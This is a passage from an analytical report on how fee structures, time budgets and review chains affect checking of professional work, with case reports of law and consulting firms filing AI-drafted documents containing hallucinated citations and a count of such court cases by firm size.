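The state also changed more than the fee. The hourly system required nearly every lawyer in South Carolina to take these cases, while the flat-fee system used a smaller group whom the state selected and whose contracts it could decline to renew, so these lawyers had future work to lose. Schwall's outcome data, from 10 of the state's 46 counties, also combined private lawyers paid by the state with those paid by clients, which would hide part of any effect. The study therefore does not show that flat fees are harmless, but it is consistent with the idea that the prospect of future work can make up for a fee that doesn't reward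 effort, as repeat business did in the invented fee example.

A fee can also cover some tasks and not others. England and Wales introduced standard fees for part of legal aid lawyers' work and kept paying separately for the rest. In *Standard fees for legal aid*, Fenn, Gray and Rickman (2007) compared cases from before and after the change and found that lawyers shifted effort between the two kinds of work, as economic theory predicts when a contract rewards only some tasks. They did not study case outcomes. By the same logic, a firm that bills separately for review should do more of it than one that includes review in the price of the draft.

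Whoever pays a fixed fee can try to prevent corner-cutting by requiring a minimum amount of work. Immigration legal aid in England does this, but the minimum is an average across a provider's cases, so a provider could offset a neglected case with a thorough one. Public Law Project, an advocacy body, objects in *How Immigration Legal Aid is Paid* (2026) that an average ignores what each client needs, and that the Legal Aid Agency is unlikely to notice inaccurate hours. A firm that promised its clients an average number of review hours per AI draft could likewise neglect some drafts and make up the hours on others.

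### The same lawyer with two kinds of client

The amount of a fee may matter as much as its form. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, examined 64,209 felony charges in Bexar County, Texas, from 2005 to 2013. Many lawyers there took both court-assigned and private clients, so the researchers could compare the same lawyer's results for the two groups in the same year.

Clients who were assigned a lawyer had a conviction rate 18.3 percentage points higher than clients who hired one privately. Differences between the cases accounted for 44% of the gap. About 46%, or 8 points, remained after the researchers also allowed for differences between lawyers. Lawyers closed assigned cases roughly 13% sooner than similar private ones. In a 2010 survey of 93 local lawyers, respondents said they typically spent 16.8 hours on an assigned felony and 33.5 on a private one. Those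 who gave figures for both reported a smaller gap, with 16.3 hours on an assigned felony and 26.7 on a private one.

Private defence lawyers often charge flat fees too, so these gaps do not measure the effect of flat fees. For one minor drug charge, a San Antonio firm quoted $1,000 to $4,000, while the county paid $500 for a guilty plea. At the local market rate of $200 an hour, the private fee pays for 5 to 20 hours of work and the county's fee pays for 2.5 hours. Private clients also choose their lawyer, although Agan and colleagues found little sign that a closer match between lawyer and client would have narrowed the gap.

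Private and assigned clients may also differ in ways that court records do not show. When the researchers compared the same defendant across different cases, most of the gap in convictions and similar outcomes disappeared, but gaps in incarceration, fines and sentence length remained. They distrust this comparison because someone who can afford a lawyer the second time has probably had other changes in their life. In the published version, Agan and colleagues (2021) conclude that weak lawyers choosing assigned work are not the main cause, and that reform should address the incentive to put in less effort.

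### Problems with paying by the hour

Bexar County also provides an example of flat fees apparently helping clients. Until July 2009, a lawyer whose client pleaded guilty could take a flat fee, but one who got the case dismissed had to claim hourly pay, which a judge could reduce or refuse. A quick guilty plea was therefore the safest way to get paid. The county then removed this penalty for doing more work by allowing flat fees for dismissals as well. Compared with private clients, assigned clients became less likely to plead guilty and more likely to get a deferred adjudication, in which the court drops the case if the defendant stays out of trouble. The dismissal rate did not change, and Agan and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

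Hourly pay rewards effort only if the payer accepts the hours. In a 2019 survey of North Carolina's assigned counsel that Lee describes, over 15% of lawyers said a judge cut their hours at least once a month, by nearly four hours on average. Over 46% said they claimed fewer hours than they had worked, in about eight cases a month, partly to avoid the humiliation of a judge cutting their claim in open court. An hour that a lawyer expects to lose this way earns nothing, like an extra hour under a flat fee. Commercial clients who refuse to pay for review could weaken the incentive to check AI drafts in the same way, although judges guarding public money may be stricter than companies.

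These unclaimed hours also mean that Lee's main result may understate how much effort fell. After the switch to flat fees, lawyers reported round numbers of hours less often, which may mean that they had begun to keep accurate records. If they had under-reported their hours before the switch, their real effort fell by more than 11%.

The opposite problem is padding. Schwall notes that inflated hours add to the bill without helping the client, and that lawyers paid by the hour may also do real work that is of no use. South Carolina reviewed whether the hours claimed were reasonable, which limited padding but could not show whether the work had helped the client. Hourly billing also risks overwork, because it pays as much for the eleventh hour of the day as for the first, even if a tired reviewer misses more.

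### A laboratory market for credence goods

Experimenters can change one rule at a time, which states rarely do. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set up a market with 936 students as buyers and sellers. Each seller posted separate prices for a cheap service and an expensive one. Buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which service they needed, and half the time it was the expensive one. The seller then found out what the buyer needed and chose which service to deliver and which price to charge.

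The cheap service cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. A service was worth 10 to the buyer if it solved the buyer's problem and nothing if it did not. A seller who charged 8 for the expensive service earned 2 by delivering it and 6 by delivering the cheap one instead.

The researchers varied four conditions. Liability required the seller to deliver a service that solved the problem. Verifiability meant the seller could charge only for the service delivered. Reputation let buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds, and competition let them choose among four sellers. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade achieved in each market.

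| | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability or verifiability** | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| **Verifiability** | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| **Liability** | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| **Liability and verifiability** | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. In the basic market, 53% of buyers who needed the expensive service got the cheap one. With verifiability, 60% did. Under standard theory, verifiability should have solved the problem completely, because sellers would reassure buyers by posting prices that earned the same profit on both services. Only about 4% of the posted prices did so. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which earned the seller 4 and 2 respectively.

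An itemized legal bill provides something like verifiability, since the client can see what the firm did. But the client can't see whether it was enough, and if careful review earns the firm less than drafting, the firm still has a reason to do too little review.

Without liability or verifiability, competition lowered the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 but did not reliably improve the service. Combining reputation, competition and verifiability reduced the share of inadequate service to 36%. Liability alone did not stop overcharging, which in the experiment is the equivalent of padding a bill. When buyers needed only the cheap service and sellers delivered it, 75% of sellers charged for the expensive one.

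In the basic market, 27% of sellers gave buyers the service they needed in every round, even though cheating paid better.

Liability in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment was much stronger than any real law, because it made inadequate service impossible. A client with a malpractice claim has to discover the error and prove that it caused a loss. The student buyers could also tell from their earnings in each round whether the service had worked, which clients of professional firms often cannot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preventing bad service works better than making the bill more transparent, but it does not show how well a real threat of penalties would prevent bad service.

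### Time budgets and unfinished audit work

Assigned counsel often work alone, while auditors work in a hierarchy with a formal review chain. An audit manager divides the work into steps and sets a time budget for each, and staff sign off each step as they finish it. *Premature sign-off* means signing off a step without completing it. Whatever the client pays, a time budget puts junior staff in a position similar to that of a lawyer on a flat fee, because extra hours bring no reward and may look like incompetence.

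Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, surveyed staff of all ranks at the four largest accounting firms in the UK. The responses suggested that auditors who sign off unfinished work or under-report their hours usually do so knowingly, and that auditors under time pressure work a lot in their personal time. Experienced auditors tended to blame juniors for the problem. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how many audit steps were skipped or whether completing them would have revealed any errors.

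Auditors appear to distinguish between a tight time budget and a close deadline. In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure Versus Time Budget*, senior auditors said they faced deadline pressure more often, and most found it more stressful. Yet both seniors and junior staff associated budget pressure more closely with lower audit quality. Auditors can respond to a close deadline by adding people or working late, but a tight budget discourages those extra hours.

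The earlier research that Nehme and colleagues review suggests which work auditors cut first. Coram and colleagues (2004) found that budget pressure made auditors more willing to accept doubtful evidence, and that auditors tested fewer items mainly where the risk of a misstatement was low. Margheim and Pany (1986) found that auditors signed off prematurely more often on steps they considered less important. Auditors who cut corners therefore seem to choose where to do so, and the damage depends on how well they judge the risk.

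Fees can affect an audit before the work starts. Houston (1999) found that senior audit staff adjusted their planned hours less for riskier clients when the fee was under pressure. Partners and managers decide during planning how much checking the budget will allow, so a low fee could reduce checking even if juniors completed every planned step.

Firms may not notice this, because staff don't report all the hours they work over budget. Lightner and colleagues (1982) traced under-reporting partly to accountants' wish to seem competent and to keep realization high. Otley and Pierce (1996) concluded that teams would meet their budgets far less often if seniors didn't cut corners or under-report their hours. When a firm bases next year's budget on this year's recorded hours, under-reporting makes that budget tighter.

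Studies differ on whether tighter budgets lead to worse work. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006) found that premature sign-off rose as budgets tightened but fell again when they became very tight, possibly because people stop trying to meet a target they regard as impossible. Pierce and Sweeney (2004) concluded that budgets mattered less than earlier studies had suggested, and Paino and colleagues (2019) put more weight on leadership style and the review process. Svanström's *Time Pressure, Training Activities and Dysfunctional Auditor Behaviour* (2016), a study of small audit firms, found less such behaviour where auditors had more training.

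The evidence on leverage is less direct. *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type, and the incidence of reduced audit* (Gundry and Liyanarachchi, 2007) found that lower-ranking auditors in New Zealand cut corners more often than senior ones. If this holds generally, a firm with more juniors per partner will have more unfinished steps for each partner to catch. But juniors also do more of the routine steps that people are most tempted to skip, and seniors review more of their work. To separate these effects, a researcher would need the hours each rank worked on many audits and a record of errors found later, but surveys of auditors' behaviour contain neither.

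### Applying these results to AI drafts

Many people do less of a task when doing more of it earns them nothing, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI drafts. The size of the effect probably does not carry over, because AI changes what hours measure. Suppose a memo took 10 hours to draft and 3 to check, and AI cuts the drafting to 1 hour. The total falls from 13 hours to 4, a drop of 69%, even if the lawyer checks the memo as carefully as before. If the lawyer doesn't check it, the total falls to 1 hour. Lee and Schwall could treat falling hours as a rough sign of falling effort, but a study of AI drafts would need to measure checking separately.

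AI also makes a full check easier to afford under a fixed fee. The firm in this example saves nine hours on drafting, so it could spend three on checking and still save six. But skipping the check would save another three hours, and nothing in the flat-fee studies suggests that firms ignore such savings.

A neglected criminal case often leaves visible signs, such as few motions or a guilty plea on the first day, whereas an unchecked AI draft can contain every section and citation a reader expects. The closest older parallel is premature sign-off, in which auditors mark steps as done without doing them, so the audit file looks complete. But those auditors can choose to skip the steps they think are safe. That choice is harder with an AI draft because its tone is equally confident throughout, so a partial check could miss the worst errors.

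The sellers in Dulleck and colleagues' credence-goods experiment knew what each buyer needed without paying for a diagnosis, and they still gave some buyers less. A firm has to spend money checking an AI draft to find out whether it is adequate. The experiment's result on liability therefore concerns sellers who could do the right thing without investigating first. Firms that underestimate how often AI drafts go wrong might not check them even under strong liability.

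The lawyers in the flat-fee studies also had much less money and support than a large firm. North Carolina's assigned counsel typically had no support staff and earned an average of $15.62 an hour after overheads. A large firm has more people who could catch an error, though each could assume that someone else has already checked, and it usually has a more valuable reputation to protect.

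## Case reports of unchecked AI drafts from law and consulting firms

Several large firms sent out AI drafts that nobody had checked, even though they had plenty of people who could have caught an error. Court cases give the most detail about how this happened, because a judge can order lawyers to explain a false citation in sworn statements. Lawyers facing punishment have a reason to describe the error as a one-off, but in two cases the dated emails and drafts behind their statements make it possible to trace false citations from the AI tool to the court.

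### Lacey v. State Farm

Lacey v. State Farm is a California insurance dispute in which two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the policyholder, Jackie Lacey. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to settle arguments over evidence. He met both sides on 7 April 2025, and they agreed that each side would send him a short extra brief. An associate at K&L Gates offered to write Lacey's. Two days later, a lawyer at Ellis George emailed the associate and a K&L Gates partner an outline full of case citations. The lawyer had used several AI tools to produce the outline but did not tell them, and they did not ask.

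Wilner's order, which the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published with the lawyers' statements, shows how the outline went unchecked. The associate looked up every case from their own research, but none of the cases in the outline. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and assumed that someone there had already checked them. The partner read the draft on a Saturday morning and gave "high-level comments" without looking at individual citations. On Sunday, the Ellis George lawyer approved the revised draft and said the firm would finalize and file it. The partner presumed that this would include a cite-check, but didn't ask. On Monday, Ellis George had trouble with the filing system around the noon deadline, and the brief was filed unchecked.

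About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the first errors the same day, because the brief had interested him and he wanted to read the cases. He wrote that he had nearly included the false material in an order. When he emailed the lawyers about two citations, they removed those two and sent back a version that still had about half a dozen other AI errors. The associate's covering email thanked him for catching the mistakes but did not mention AI. The associate says there was no reason to suspect that AI had been used.

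The K&L Gates partner later checked the whole brief and listed ten citations that needed changing. Two were to cases the partner could not find, two had only a wrong page number, and six had errors in the quoted text, which a reader could discover only by opening the decision. Looking up the case names alone would have caught only the first two.

Wilner threw out the briefs and denied Lacey's motion for the evidence her lawyers sought. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees and $5,000 went towards the nearly $25,000 that State Farm's lawyers had spent on their brief and the hearing. Lacey paid none of the money. Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not punish any individual lawyer.

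K&L Gates already blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had completed training, and neither the partner nor the associate had access. This did not stop AI text from arriving by email from another firm. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) mentions a similar case in Alberta, where a ruling held a lawyer responsible for false citations in a brief that a contractor had drafted, even though the lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm.

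### Butler Snow

The K&L Gates associate trusted a senior lawyer at another firm, while the Butler Snow lawyers who let false citations through all worked on the same team.

The firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a suit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Younger lawyers usually wrote the first drafts, a partner revised them, and a second partner led the practice group. In May 2025, a lawyer below partner rank drafted two routine motions and sent them for review. The first was only about when Johnson would give evidence, because both sides agreed that he should. The revising partner asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added five false citations without looking any of them up.

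According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), the drafter read the partner's additions for spelling and grammar, and told the court that it was not normal practice to check citations that supervisors had added. The group leader did not read the first motion. The leader scanned the second on a Sunday evening and approved it within about 15 minutes, looking mainly at the facts and headings, because the partner had already reviewed it. The partner, the drafter and the group leader were all named on both motions.

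The drafter's habit of trusting the partner's citations may have been fairly safe before AI. The group leader explained that partners mostly took such citations from the team's earlier briefs in similar cases, so the cases at least existed. After the errors were discovered, Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the lawyers' other federal filings in Alabama since April 2023. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations and found no other fabricated ones. The habit became dangerous once the partner started using ChatGPT, and nothing in the draft showed that the citations now came from a different source.

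Lack of time does little to explain the failure to check in this case. The second motion contained one false citation, and the drafter circulated the final version nearly 21 hours before filing it. Judge Anna Manasco wrote that even a spot check would have quickly revealed the problem.

Johnson's lawyers reported the citations eight days after the first motion. Butler Snow noted that the legal points were correct, and Lacey's lawyers had made a similar argument. Manasco called it "pure luck" that Butler Snow's points were correct, and added that leniency on this ground would make unchecked AI more tempting to lawyers who are already sure of their conclusion. In the model by Huang and colleagues, people who overestimate the AI system's reliability delegate too much to it. An expert who knows that a draft's legal points are correct can easily overestimate the system's reliability, because the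 draft agrees with what the expert already believes.

Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about false AI output in June 2023 and required them to get written permission before using such tools for research. Butler Snow still had to pay for the clean-up. If each of the 2,400 citations took ten minutes to check, Morgan Lewis spent 400 hours. That would cost $240,000 at an assumed $600 an hour, while most of the earlier fines Manasco listed were between $500 and $5,000. The clean-up alone could therefore come close to the $278,000 loss at which the fixed-fee firm in the earlier invented example would start to check voluntarily.

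She also doubted that reprimands and modest fines achieve much when the client keeps the lawyer. A representative of Alabama's attorney general told her that the group leader remained the office's "counsel of choice". *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) puts the client's payments to Butler Snow since 2020 at more than $40 million. In one version of the invented example, the fear of losing future work made checking worthwhile. Here the client knew about the errors and still wanted to keep the lawyer, so that fear may be a weak incentive when the lawyer has handled the client's cases for over 20 years.

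### Gordon Rees

A lawyer at Gordon Rees, a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers, filed false citations in the bankruptcy of Jackson Hospital in Alabama, and the firm's management knew nothing about them. According to the court opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025), the lawyer had taken on one of the hospital's creditors as a client at the request of a close friend. The lawyer admitted having little experience with such cases and no time to make up for it.

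In July 2025, the judge, Christopher Hawkins, rejected two of the creditor's motions. Four days later, the lawyer filed a request to reconsider that contained invented quotations and misdescribed cases. The hospital and its lender pointed out these errors about a month later, on 21 August. On 26 August, the lawyer filed two more documents, which contained further errors and attributed one of the invented quotations to a different case.

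At a hearing that day, Hawkins asked whether anyone had used AI on the first document. The lawyer said no, and explained that a younger attorney had started it and that the lawyer had finished it without checking the citations properly. The lawyer later admitted to misleading the court, having known that someone had used AI and that this person was not an associate at the firm. Gordon Rees (2025) quoted the original explanation in its own account to the court, so a reader who saw only that account could easily mistake the case for a typical review failure, in which a junior drafts and a busy senior doesn't check.

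Gordon Rees's policy since June 2023 had required "the user" to verify AI material before it left the firm. This left all the checking to the person with the least time and did not add a second reader. The firm has since required its lawyers to check every citation in a filing or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so. The firm paid the hospital and the lender $55,721 for their legal fees. Judge Hawkins reprimanded the lawyer and withdrew the lawyer's permission to appear in the case, but did not sanction the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* describes the lawyer as a former employee of the firm. Gordon Rees reviewed the lawyer's other filings and found one more with suspected AI errors, in a Georgia state court.

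In February 2026, about five months after the new cite-checking rule, Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported another accusation against Gordon Rees. In Huynh v. Redis Labs, the opposing lawyers argued that many of the firm's citations were faulty. For example, the firm cited a decision to argue against ending a case as punishment for a party's conduct, but the appeal court in that decision had faulted the trial judge for not ending the case. This is an opponent's allegation, and lawyers misdescribed cases long before AI. If it is correct, checking only that the decision existed would not have caught the error.

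### Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, had a separate citation review, which also failed. On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for liquidators trying to recover the Prince group's assets. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed false citations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner leading the case, wrote to the judge on 18 April that he had learned of the errors two days earlier. His letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), came with a list of corrections to the motion and several related documents.

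Dietderich acknowledged that the team had not followed the firm's AI policy and that the citation review had missed the AI errors. Wilbur reports that the firm gives lawyers access to generative AI only after two training modules and instructs them in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency …* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections. Many of these fix page numbers or formatting, and Dietderich attributed some errors wholly or partly to people, so the total is not a count of hallucinations. Because the review missed ordinary slips as well as AI errors, it was probably too light in general.

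The Sullivan & Cromwell case is the best known of these, but it is one of the least useful for finding out why checks fail, because the firm has not publicly identified who drafted the motion, who reviewed the citations or how much time they had. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* notes that the firm's letter did not name the AI tool either. Above the Law suggests that people edit more lightly once software has done the early steps, but admits that outsiders don't know how automated the firm's process was.

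The consequences for the client seem to have been limited. Above the Law estimates that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks. The court gave them the recognition they needed on 11 June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026), and the firm was still representing them in July.

### Pinsent Masons

In a London case, the review chain was more conventional and no opponent was looking for mistakes. Pinsent Masons had applied to transfer a batch of insolvency appointments from one practitioner to others. Judges almost always decide such applications without a hearing. The respondent did not appear (Mullen, 2026, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*).

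Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* describes a junior lawyer who researched and wrote a letter to the court with an AI tool that their firm was piloting. The letter, dated 30 March 2026, misstated a procedural rule, and Judge Mark Mullen noticed. The firm replied on 14 April with a second AI-generated letter, which he found "not credible". A senior associate and a partner had failed to check the junior's work, and neither seems to have known that the junior had used AI. Mullen criticized the senior associate for not investigating after his first warning.

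So (2026) reports in *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* that the judge would have let the matter rest if the firm had apologised properly and covered the clients' costs for the letter. By the May hearing, another firm had taken over the clients, and Pinsent Masons had referred itself to its regulator and agreed to bear the costs of the incident.

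### Deloitte's reports for two governments

Deloitte wrote reports for two governments that published them, and outsiders then found false references that the firm and presumably the officials had missed.

Under a federal contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte Australia reviewed an automated system for penalizing jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version in October, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used a GPT-4o model. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said the substance and recommendations of the review had not changed.

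Deloitte wrote a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. The plan is more than 500 pages long and came out in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited papers that did not exist, including some attributed to real researchers. Deloitte stood by the recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations.

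In court, a false citation usually leads to an inquiry into who did what. Deloitte's teams never had to explain publicly who added the references, who reviewed them or when, so the consulting cases show that the checks failed but not how. Unlike the law firms, Deloitte defended itself by treating the references as separable from the advice. This is easier in consulting, where a recommendation can rest on interviews and data as well as on published papers. But a client who cannot judge the advice directly may be relying on the references as a sign that the rest is sound.

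### Where the checks failed

| Case | Where the AI text came from | Who let it through | Who found it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacey | Lawyer at the other firm | Both firms | Wilner, who was deciding the dispute | Same day |
| Butler Snow | Partner | Drafter and group leader | Opponent | 8 days |
| Gordon Rees | Someone other than an associate | Lawyer in charge | Opponents | About a month |
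| Sullivan & Cromwell | Unknown | Citation reviewers | Opponent | About a week |
| Pinsent Masons | Junior lawyer | Senior associate and partner | Judge | About two weeks at most |
| Deloitte Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Academic | Weeks |
| Deloitte Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Journalists | Six months |

In three of the law cases, the people who should have checked the draft did not know that it contained AI text. Their firms had rules or controls for AI, but reviewers can hardly follow a special procedure for AI text when they do not know it is there. The cite-checking rules that Butler Snow and Gordon Rees announced afterwards look more promising because they cover every citation, whatever its source.

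Senior lawyers' text seems particularly likely to go unchecked, because a partner who adds a passage late may have nobody more senior to review it. The drafter at Butler Snow could have looked up the cases in minutes but didn't see this as part of the job. Butler Snow's general counsel told the court that the firm now needed to make clear that juniors must verify anything they sign, even when it comes from a senior colleague. A junior whose promotion depends on that colleague may still find it awkward to check the colleague's work.

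Drafts can also go unchecked when work moves between firms. American courts often require lawyers from another state to work with a local lawyer, who may do little more than sign and file what the others wrote. Browne Jacobson's *When AI 'hallucinates' in court* says the local counsel became a "rubber stamp" in Withers v. City of Aberdeen, where both sides filed false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. Manasco cites an earlier case in which a judge sanctioned lawyers who had let others use their signatures on motions they never received.

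Urgency is common in these cases but only partly explains the lack of checking. Sullivan & Cromwell was filing an emergency motion, and the lawyer at Gordon Rees was short of time. But K&L Gates had the AI outline for five days before the deadline, and its associate checked other cases in that time. A deadline can leave no time for the final cite-check, which matters more if everyone has been leaving the checking until then.

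Outside warnings did not reliably lead to a full check either. Lacey's lawyers removed the two citations that Wilner had asked about and left the rest. The Gordon Rees lawyer and Pinsent Masons each answered a complaint with new documents containing new errors. The K&L Gates partner said the problem had seemed likely to be limited to the citations Wilner had identified, perhaps because of the filing trouble. That is a fair guess for a human error, but AI errors tend to cluster because one unchecked session can produce many citations. Finding one false case should therefore make a reviewer suspect all the others from the same source.

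### Fees and workload in these cases

Neither Wilner nor Manasco attributed the failure to how the client paid. Their orders describe emails, drafts and review habits in detail but do not discuss whether the firms charged by the hour. Butler Snow received $40 million from its client, but that total does not show whether an extra hour of checking would have earned the firm anything. The Gordon Rees lawyer took the case for a friend, so profit was an unlikely motive for taking it, though other paid work may still have competed for the lawyer's time.

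More is known about Deloitte's prices. Its Australian contract had a stated value and payment in instalments, which resembles a fixed fee, but a consulting firm can also bill by the day up to a maximum. Even if the fee was fixed, that would not show whether the firm cut the review to protect its margin or planned a normal review that missed the references.

The evidence on staffing is better than the evidence on workload. Butler Snow's practice of having younger lawyers draft under two supervising partners is on record, and statements from the drafter and the group leader link it directly to the missing check. On workload, Mullen wrote that the Pinsent Masons lawyers were "no doubt under considerable pressure at times", which reads as a courteous assumption rather than a finding. The partner at Butler Snow returned one set of revisions at 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which suggests long hours,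 but the order does not establish whether tiredness contributed to the decision to trust ChatGPT.

We also cannot tell from cases like these how often checks work. When a cite-check catches a false citation, the drafter deletes it and no outsider hears about it. A firm that misses half of its false citations can end up with one embarrassing case, the same as a firm that misses one in a thousand but handles far more AI drafts. Outsiders reported every error described here, so the collection leans towards errors that outsiders can find. Above the Law puts the number of known court cases at over a thousand, but a missing argument or a flawed contract clause would probably never appear on such a list.

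To test whether the type of fee affects how reviewers check AI drafts, a researcher would need similar drafts from the same firm under hourly and fixed fees, with a record of which sources each reviewer opened. Morgan Lewis's review of 2,400 citations comes closest to this data, but it covered one team, and its published results do not separate the filings by fee type or by whether anyone used AI.

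## What counts of court cases show about firm size

Most firms known to have filed false AI citations are solo practices or small firms with few or no juniors. K&L Gates and Sullivan & Cromwell are exceptions. This pattern is only weak evidence that leverage has little to do with unchecked drafts, because the counts cover only errors that somebody noticed, and there is no matching count of how many briefs firms of each size file.

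### The Charlotin database

Nearly all the counts come from the AI Hallucination Cases database, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

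Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI. He generally leaves out accusations that no court endorsed, and he does not try to track every fake citation. A false citation therefore reaches the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

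Each entry in the list gives the court, date, type of party, AI tool, kind of error and outcome, but not the size of the firm. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, analysed the list on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by then. Only 116 of the 587 are marked as leading to a professional sanction.

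The total for all countries may now be growing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mainly to better AI models and tools. But the database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter figure. Some of the additions were probably older decisions, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

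### Pfefferkorn's count by firm size

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the database on 9 October 2025 and looked up the lawyers' firms one by one. The sample has 114 American cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that the court or the opponent blamed on AI or suspected AI of causing. The court orders date from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. Pfefferkorn took firm sizes from websites and directories, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the sample includes 129 firms or offices.

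| Lawyers in the firm | Firms or offices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (solo practice) | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

The 11 firms with more than 25 lawyers include Butler Snow, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The last two are included because of the same brief. Five lawyers appear in more than one case, including one who appears in four cases within 30 days. All five worked alone or in small firms, but counting each of them once would lower the combined share of solo and small firms only from 90% to 89%.

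Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2026. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers, but it studies how the lawyers' candour affected the sanctions. Pfefferkorn's sample is now only about a fifth the size of the database's list of American lawyer cases.

Half the entries in the table are solo practices, which have no leverage. If high leverage were the main cause of unchecked drafts, most entries should be firms with many juniors per partner. The lack of a second reader is a simpler explanation and fits the table better. A solo lawyer may employ a paralegal, but often nobody else reads the brief before it goes to court.

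Pfefferkorn's table shows that unchecked drafts are not limited to firms with high leverage, but it cannot show whether leverage makes them more likely, partly because size and leverage are different. A firm with two partners and 18 associates has a leverage of nine, while one with 400 partners and 800 other lawyers has a leverage of two. The table would put the first among the small firms and the second among the largest.

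### Who files the briefs

Small firms could account for 90% of the cases simply because they file 90% of the briefs. If *s* is their share of the cases and *b* is their share of all briefs, their rate compared with that of larger firms is

relative rate = (s ÷ b) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − b))

With *s* at 90%, the result depends entirely on *b*.

| Share of briefs filed by firms of up to 25 lawyers | Their rate compared with larger firms |
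|---|---|
| 50% | 9 times as high |
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |

Good figures for *b* are hard to find. Above the Law cites older American Bar Association data in which 95% of law firms have 20 lawyers or fewer, but these firms' share of briefs may be smaller. If 95 firms have three lawyers each and five firms have 200 each, the 95 small firms have only 22% of the lawyers.

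The closest available figure comes from the Duke Bolch Judicial Institute's *Survey of Members of Seven National Bar Organizations* (2019), which covered 503 members of groups for trial lawyers and other litigators. About 55% worked alone or in firms of up to 25 lawyers. If every respondent filed the same number of briefs, small firms would have about 7.5 times as many court cases per brief as larger ones.

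That estimate is probably too high. The survey was not a random sample, and more than a quarter of respondents belonged to the American College of Trial Lawyers, which admits members by invitation only. Larger firms also tend to put several lawyers on one brief. If larger firms put three lawyers on every brief and small firms put one, small firms would file 78% of the briefs and their rate would be about 2.5 times that of larger firms.

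Comparing solo lawyers with firms of 2 to 25 in the same survey is more useful for judging the value of a second reader, because both are small practices. Solo lawyers were 12% of respondents and 50% of Pfefferkorn's entries, while lawyers in firms of 2 to 25 were 43% and 40%. Solo lawyers thus appear in the entries about 4.6 times as often per lawyer. If two lawyers worked on each brief in the firms of 2 to 25, the ratio per brief would be 2.3. This is weak evidence that a second reader helps, since solo lawyers may be less likely to join the groups surveyed.

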